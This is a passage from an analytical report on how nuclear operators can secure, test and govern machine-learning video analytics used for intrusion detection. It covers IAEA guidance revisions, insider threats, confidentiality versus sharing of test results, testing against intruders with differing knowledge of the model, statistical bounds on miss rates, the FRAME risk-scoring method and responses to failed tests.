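The IAEA is also revising INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, the broader 2011 document that many states use as a benchmark for physical protection. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, had a project document for Revision 6 by August 2024, according to its own list. WNTI's *Chairs Report IAEA NSGC 27* (2025) describes INFCIRC/225 as one of four top-level security documents under revision. According to WNTI's *RSS Summary Meeting Report* (2025), experts held a third meeting on these revisions in Vienna in August 2025. The work was still under way when NTI published its proposals in February 2026.

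NTI wants the new version to recommend national or site-level programmes against insider threats, with documented procedures and regular reviews. The current text states that insiders can use their access, authority and knowledge to bypass protection, but NTI considers its coverage of insider threats too limited. A formal programme could give an operator a clear basis for controlling access to model files, though NTI's proposal on insiders does not single out models.

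The revised recommendations are unlikely to list machine learning files in detail, and perhaps they should not. NTI argues that they should define what protection has to achieve and leave technical methods to lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update more quickly. A sentence in the information-security guide stating that it covers trained models and their data would resolve much of the current uncertainty without tying the main recommendations to a particular technology.

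NTI drew on a 2025 paper about the revision by Sarah Case Lackner, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). She and Zarka recommend that highly digitalized facilities prioritize reliability and resilience. For video analytics, that would mean planning to continue detection after a model has leaked or failed. An operator needs both NTI's insider programmes, which would make a leak less likely, and the resilience that VCDNP recommends, which would reduce the consequences of one.

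### Products on the open market

Confidentiality rules cannot make a commercial product secret again. The IAEA acknowledges that it may be impractical to classify information that is already public or compromised. An operator's contract can protect the site's settings, but it does not bind the supplier's other customers.

The operator can still try to hide which product it uses. The IAEA treats the types of sensors at a facility as confidential, so the link between a site and a product may be sensitive even when the product's manual is not. But public tenders, job advertisements and a supplier's list of customers can each reveal the link. Freedom of information laws may also require a public body to release documents, and in some states a classification mark does not automatically exempt them.

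StJohn-Green and his co-author expect artificial intelligence to make concealment harder, because language models can combine scattered public facts and infer what is missing. They cite work by VCDNP on this risk but don't test how accurately a model can reconstruct a site's protection. The risk exists even without AI, since a patient person could compare a tender with a supplier's press release.

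Keeping the site's configuration secret still helps, because someone who owns the same product cannot learn the configuration from it. Integrity controls also help, even when anyone can buy the product, because they stop an insider from replacing the installed model with an altered one. The rules can protect a site from many consequences of a leak or a malicious change, but they provide little protection against weaknesses the site shares with every other customer.

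### Secrecy and independent testing

Excessive secrecy can leave those shared weaknesses uncorrected. An outside researcher without a need to know cannot examine an installed system, and a strict non-disclosure agreement may prevent an operator from discussing test results with other customers. The IAEA recognizes a related problem in engineering, where withholding design information can create risks if the people who design or operate a system don't know enough about it.

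StJohn-Green and his co-author describe how this can happen between sites. An operator that has fixed a weakness may think the details no longer matter, while an adversary could use them against another facility with the same equipment. This is a reason to protect the details, but also to tell the other facility about the weakness.

Suppose that ten sites use the same video analytics and that each site's annual test has a 20% chance of finding a particular weakness. If the tests are independent and nobody shares the results, an average of two sites will know about it after a year. If they share everything, the chance that all ten know is

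$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The tests would not be fully independent in practice, especially if every site used the same test footage, so the benefit would be smaller. Sharing also increases the number of people who could leak the weakness. A leaked report could help an intruder at all ten sites until the supplier trains and tests a better model, which may take months.

There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping a new, unrepaired weakness confidential than for concealing the existence of a testing programme or a general account of its methods. Similarly, under IAEA guidance, an operator can usually disclose that security exercises take place, but the scenarios and results remain confidential. The guidance also provides for independent audits and external inspections by people who can keep sensitive information secure.

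An operator that finds a weakness affecting several sites could give the details to the supplier and regulator, and the regulator could warn the other sites without naming the one that found it. Independent researchers could test the commercial product on footage from outside the site, while authorized assessors examine the version installed there.

If a non-disclosure agreement lets a supplier forbid its customers to report weaknesses, it protects the supplier's reputation but puts other sites at risk. The agreement should therefore explicitly allow the operator to give test results to its regulator and independent assessors, and require the supplier to warn other customers about weaknesses in the parts of the model they share.

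## Testing protection against an informed adversary

### Component tests, whole-system tests and vulnerability assessments

Assessors can test a single camera, run an exercise that involves the whole protection system, or look for ways to defeat it. A good result on one of these tests may be poor evidence of how the others would turn out.

A component test checks one piece of equipment. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* describes operability tests in which a guard walks into the area a sensor covers without trying to defeat the sensor. Staff in the central alarm station then confirm that they received an alarm and a picture clear enough to show that a person caused it. Sites normally repeat these tests between once a shift and once a week. Calibration tests follow a fixed procedure to check whether the sensor still has the required probability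 of sensing.

These tests can establish that the video analytics are running, that the camera points in the right direction and that the model detects a person walking normally in that day's weather. An automatic self-test could also feed the model stored clips of people. The same model with the same settings should give the same results on these clips every time, so a change suggests that someone has altered the model or its settings. The IAEA wants self-tests to supplement manual tests, because self-tests can't check a sensor's alignment.

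A whole-system performance test also involves the operators who assess alarms and the guards who respond. The IAEA expresses the effectiveness of the whole system as

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

where $P_I$ is the probability that the response force interrupts the intruder in time, and $P_N$ is the probability that it then defeats them. Suppose that the analytics and operators at a fence detect 77% of ordinary intruders and 19% of informed ones, as with the unhardened filter in the earlier example. A second, independent layer detects 80% of those who get past the fence, still early enough for the guards to arrive, and $P_N$ is 0.9. The system then stops about 86% of ordinary intruders and 75% of informed ones. The loss is much smaller than the fence figures alone would suggest.

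Analysts estimate $P_I$ for every credible path to a target and judge the design by the lowest value. An intruder's knowledge of the analytics may change which path has the lowest value, so an analysis that assumes an uninformed intruder can lead the site to spend money on the wrong area. Full exercises are expensive and disruptive, so a site can't run enough of them to measure how often its video analytics miss people.

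In an expert vulnerability assessment, specialists study the design, settings and perhaps the model itself to find out how an adversary might defeat them. A single reproducible failure proves that a weakness exists. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that there are no weaknesses, because the result depends on the specialists' skill and time. The assessment doesn't produce a probability, so analysts can't insert its findings directly into the formula above.

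### Comparing three levels of knowledge

The IAEA lists the amount of information an adversary might have among the things to consider when designing a test. An operator can measure its effect by repeating the same test with assessors who have different information:

| Assumed knowledge | What the assessors receive | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about the analytics | Performance against an ordinary trespasser |
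| The product | The commercial version and its public documents | Performance when an intruder can buy the same product |
| The full model | An isolated copy of the installed model and its settings | Performance after a leak |

Everything else should stay the same, including the cameras, the range of weather and lighting, the number of trials and the assessors' preparation time. The alarm operators should not know which level a trial belongs to. Assessors can't forget what they have learned, so a single team would have to start with no information and receive more at each stage. Its results might then improve through practice as well as knowledge. Separate teams avoid this problem but differ in skill, so several teams at each level would be better if the facility can afford them.

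These comparisons belong on a test bed, away from the site's working perimeter. The IAEA recommends test beds for trying equipment under many conditions and against many tactics without weakening the facility's protection. It also recommends performance tests at the site, because the surroundings affect the results. An operator can do both by comparing detection of intruders with different levels of knowledge on the test bed, then checking that ordinary detection is as good at the site as it was on the test bed.

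Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analytics miss 4 people in 100 trials when the assessors know nothing, 12 when they know the product and 30 when they have the full model. Knowing the product raises the miss rate by 8 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 1 to 15), and having the full model raises it by another 18 (7 to 29). Guarding the model files is clearly worthwhile at this site, but the operator should plan for a miss rate of at least 12%, because it can't stop an intruder from buying the product.

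Eggers and Sample note that evasion often requires knowledge of the model. If the three results were nearly equal, either evading this system does not require that knowledge or the assessors failed to use what they knew. A low miss rate at the full-model level is therefore provisional, because a better team might cause more misses with the same files.

Running only the full-model test would be a mistake, because a system that passes it may still fail the others. The IAEA warns that protection systems sometimes do better in scenarios that were expected to be harder than in ones that were expected to be easier. For example, a hardened model may resist deliberate attacks but miss ordinary people more often.

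### Thirty trials without a miss

Suppose that a model detects the tester in all 30 trials of a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{30}$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$$

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A perfect score is therefore still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. Tighter bounds need many more trials:

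| Trials | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The video filter at the hypothetical site had to pass at least 89% of genuine alarms to be better than no filter, so it could miss at most about 11%. Thirty trials without a miss would be just enough to show that the filter met this limit for the kind of intruder tested. If the filter missed one, thirty trials would not be enough, even though the observed miss rate would be only 3%.

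Independent trials are hard to achieve. If three colleagues each walk past a camera ten times on the same dry afternoon, the 30 trials have much in common. In the extreme case, the result depends entirely on who is walking, so the test amounts to three trials and the upper bound rises to 63%. Ten more walks by the same people would not lower it. Assessors should therefore vary the people, clothes, seasons and times of day, and record these for each trial so that an analyst can see which trials are related.

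Running more random trials doesn't show how well a model would detect an intruder who deliberately adapts to it. Suppose a model detects everyone in 95% of the conditions that occur at a site and nobody in the other 5%. If assessors choose conditions at random, there is a 21% chance that 30 trials will include none in which the model fails. Even a very large test would only show that the model misses 5% of intruders on average. An intruder who knew when the model fails would wait for those conditions or create them, and the model would miss that intruder every time.

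The 95% bound applies to future intrusions only if they resemble the trials, and an informed intruder has reason to choose a method that the trials didn't cover. Assessors can account for this adaptation by having a skilled team search for weaknesses, then measuring the miss rate in new trials of the attacks it found. The result still applies only to that team's best attempt, and no statistical formula can extend it to a cleverer one.

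### Acceptance criteria and retesting

The IAEA wants assessors to set pass or fail criteria before a limited test of this kind. For video analytics, a reasonable criterion would cap the upper bound on the miss rate at each level of intruder knowledge. It also needs a limit on nuisance alarms, because a model could meet the cap by raising an alarm at every movement.

A test that allows no misses can reject good models. To show with 95% confidence that a model's miss rate is below 5%, assessors can run 59 trials and accept no misses, or 181 trials and accept up to four. A model with a true miss rate of 2% would pass the shorter test only 30% of the time and the longer one 70% of the time. The longer test costs about three times as much, but it may be cheaper than replacing a model that was good enough.

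The people who run the test should have nothing to gain from the result. The IAEA calls for impartial and qualified testers, and it offers outside expert reviews through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service. A supplier can test its own product during development, but a site shouldn't use those results to decide whether to accept the product. Evaluators for the full-model test need to understand both machine learning and physical protection. Few people do, so the operator will probably need a team with specialists from each field.

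Operators should retest after any new model version, changed threshold or moved camera. The IAEA describes equipment returning to service after maintenance only once it has passed operability, functional and calibration tests. Stored clips allow a quick first check, as long as the operator keeps some of them from the supplier. Otherwise a new version may do well because its developers trained it on the test clips.

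Repeated attempts also make a pass less convincing. A model with a 10% miss rate has about a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a miss. If a supplier submits five such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 20%. The operator should keep a record of failures and require more trials for any version submitted after several of them.

After an update, assessors who repeat the full-model test with whatever misled the old model may find that it no longer works and conclude that the new model is safer, when it may only have different weaknesses. The team has to study the new model as thoroughly as it studied the old one, so frequent updates take a lot of work to evaluate properly.

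### Idaho National Laboratory's guidance and test benches

*Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a companion to the Idaho National Laboratory report on vulnerabilities, recommends extensive testing long before deployment. The tests should cover misuse as well as intended use. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, should examine both the model and the software libraries it depends on. Systems whose failure would have worse consequences need more testing and more layers of protection.

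The report lists 19 ways machine learning can fail. Several don't require an attacker, such as tilted or noisy images, operating conditions that differ from those in training, and incomplete testing. For attacks on models, it recommends combining tests with tabletop exercises, in which experts talk through unexpected situations. It also recommends methods that explain a model's decisions, systems that can keep working after a partial failure, and a human who can override the software. The override is the least convincing of these measures when a camera misses an intruder, because an operator who receives no alarm wouldn't know to intervene.

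Sample and Eggers include speed of recovery in their definition of resilience. A site could measure this by timing the replacement of a failed model with one that has passed its tests. Their suggestion that robust AI with built-in security would make many of the listed attacks obsolete is too optimistic, given Bunzel's figures for hardened classifiers. The guidance consists of recommendations and includes no trial numbers, pass marks or measurements from a nuclear site.

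The laboratory has also built simulators, described for a general audience in *How Hollywood-style 'break in' rooms are securing the future of nuclear* (Lusk, 2026). One test bench reproduces a type of camera surveillance system that many facilities use. Participants learn to check what a screen shows against what is actually happening. After an exercise, they work out where they could have detected or prevented the attack, then change procedures, inspections or products when they return home. They can come back later to test those changes on the benches.

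This last step is the most valuable for video analytics, because it could show whether a repair works before a site relies on it. But the surveillance exercise concerns interference with the video system, which is a different problem from a model misreading a genuine picture. The article, which comes from the laboratory itself, is good evidence that the facilities exist, but it gives no detection rates or comparisons from before and after training that would show how much they improve protection.

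### Scoring risks with FRAME

No operator has time to test every published attack on a model. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a way to rank them. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about the model, a chosen attacker's capabilities and the harm that various failures would cause. The program then gives each type of attack a score out of 10:

$$S = \min(10 \times L \times I,\ 10)$$

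The impact, $I$, increases with the number and severity of the harms. The likelihood, $L$, combines attacks on digital inputs with attacks in the physical world:

$$L = 1 - (1 - F_d R_d)(1 - F_p R_p)$$

Here $F$ is how feasible the attack is for the chosen attacker, $R$ is its success rate in published experiments on similar systems, and the subscripts stand for digital and physical. For an outsider at a fence, $F_d$ is close to zero, so nearly all the likelihood comes from the physical term. That generally lowers the score, because the physical attacks in the program's database succeeded less often than the digital ones.

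Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including a filter for malicious emails and a program that ranks product reviews, but none was a surveillance system. The systems' owners agreed with the rankings, and three specialists rated their accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the specialists had already seen FRAME's output, which may have influenced their ratings, and nobody compared the rankings with attacks that had occurred. The success rates also contain errors. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

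FRAME can also recalculate a score after a developer hardens the model, but the method seems to exaggerate the benefit. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against hardened models, although the old score already includes a success rate. If hardening cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the risk should fall by half, but FRAME reduces it by 70%.

An operator who uses the method should complete the questionnaire separately for each level of adversary knowledge. For an outsider who can see only a system's decisions, the program gives a score of zero to any attack that needs the full model. That score is correct for this outsider, but an operator who assessed nobody else would miss the consequences of a leak.

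The program uses ChatGPT to adapt the questionnaire and describe the highest-ranked attacks. A nuclear operator can't safely send a description of its protection system to an outside service, so it would have to use the standard questionnaire or run a language model on its own computers. With either precaution, FRAME could help the operator decide what to test first. Its scores aren't probabilities, and a low score doesn't justify accepting a model without testing it.

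### The IAEA research project

The IAEA's research project on AI security, approved on 30 April 2025, may eventually produce methods designed for nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025), the project will also produce AI-based assessment tools and training. Its aims include making facilities and countries "informed consumers" of the technology, which would help operators judge suppliers' claims.

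These are plans. According to its page, the project was still collecting or evaluating proposals, which Digital Watch said were due by 30 November 2025. A limited search found no published results, so an operator can't yet cite the project as a tested method or claim to comply with it.

At an IAEA conference in May 2026, a panel on regulation named the verification and validation of "black box" models, whose decisions are hard to interpret, as a major challenge, according to VCDNP (2026). The panel looked to IAEA research projects to investigate such issues. In a separate talk, Zarka recommended that operators consider physical and computer security risks together when assessing AI's costs and benefits.

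### Protecting results and evaluation copies

The results of comparing adversaries with different levels of knowledge show what an intruder would gain by stealing the model, and may include working examples of how to mislead it. The IAEA's draft guide treats such findings as confidential. The examples should be protected at least as carefully as the model, because someone who has them doesn't need the skill to produce them.

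The evaluators' copy of the model could also leak. An operator can keep it on an isolated computer at the test bed, record every use and require the evaluators to leave their notes and outputs there. When the work ends, someone other than the evaluators should account for every copy, as at the end of a supplier's contract.

Evaluators keep what they learn after the test ends, so those who receive the full model need the same trustworthiness checks as staff with equivalent access. Using a separate team for each of the three levels also helps, because it limits how many people learn everything.

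Reports can follow the same division. Managers may only need to know whether the system passed and what they have to pay for. The supplier needs enough detail to repair the model but usually not the site's camera layout, while the regulator may need both. The IAEA encourages operators to share lessons and to keep test data in a library that can justify later assumptions about detection. Such a library saves much repeated work, but an intruder could use it to compare the weaknesses of several sites. Storing general performance figures separately from the conditions that caused failures would be safer.

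### After a failed test

The IAEA advises operators to start corrective action immediately when a test reveals a deficiency, and to keep temporary protective measures in place until they have completed and evaluated the repair. They may also have to notify the authorities. Assessors should check whether faulty equipment or a mistake in the procedure caused the result, but operators shouldn't wait for the answer before putting the temporary measures in place.

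The right measure depends on what the model does. If it can suppress alarms from other sensors, the facility operator should remove that ability at once. The alarm station will then receive more nuisance alarms and may need extra staff, but a genuine alarm will at least reach a person.

A model that can only add alarms may be able to stay in service. The operator has to recalculate the site's protection using the miss rate from the failed test, or without the model if that rate is unknown. If the remaining sensors are sufficient, the model does no harm as long as nobody treats a lack of alarms from it as evidence that the area is clear. If they aren't, the site needs another sensor that doesn't share the weakness, and patrols or temporary equipment until that sensor is installed and tested.

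Human assessment is a good substitute when the model fails only on a few cameras or in recognizable conditions, such as fog, because a person can watch those views directly for a few hours. If the model fails everywhere, human assessment is a poor substitute, since nobody can watch dozens of quiet screens attentively all night. The facility's operator should test human assessment too, because a tired person may miss more people than the model did.

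The operator has more discretion if the model fails only when assessors have the full model. The operator might keep using it while tightening access to the files and adding a sensor, provided that the site would still meet its requirements after a leak. If the site wouldn't, or if the files may already have leaked, the operator should stop relying on the model for detection until a replacement passes the same test.
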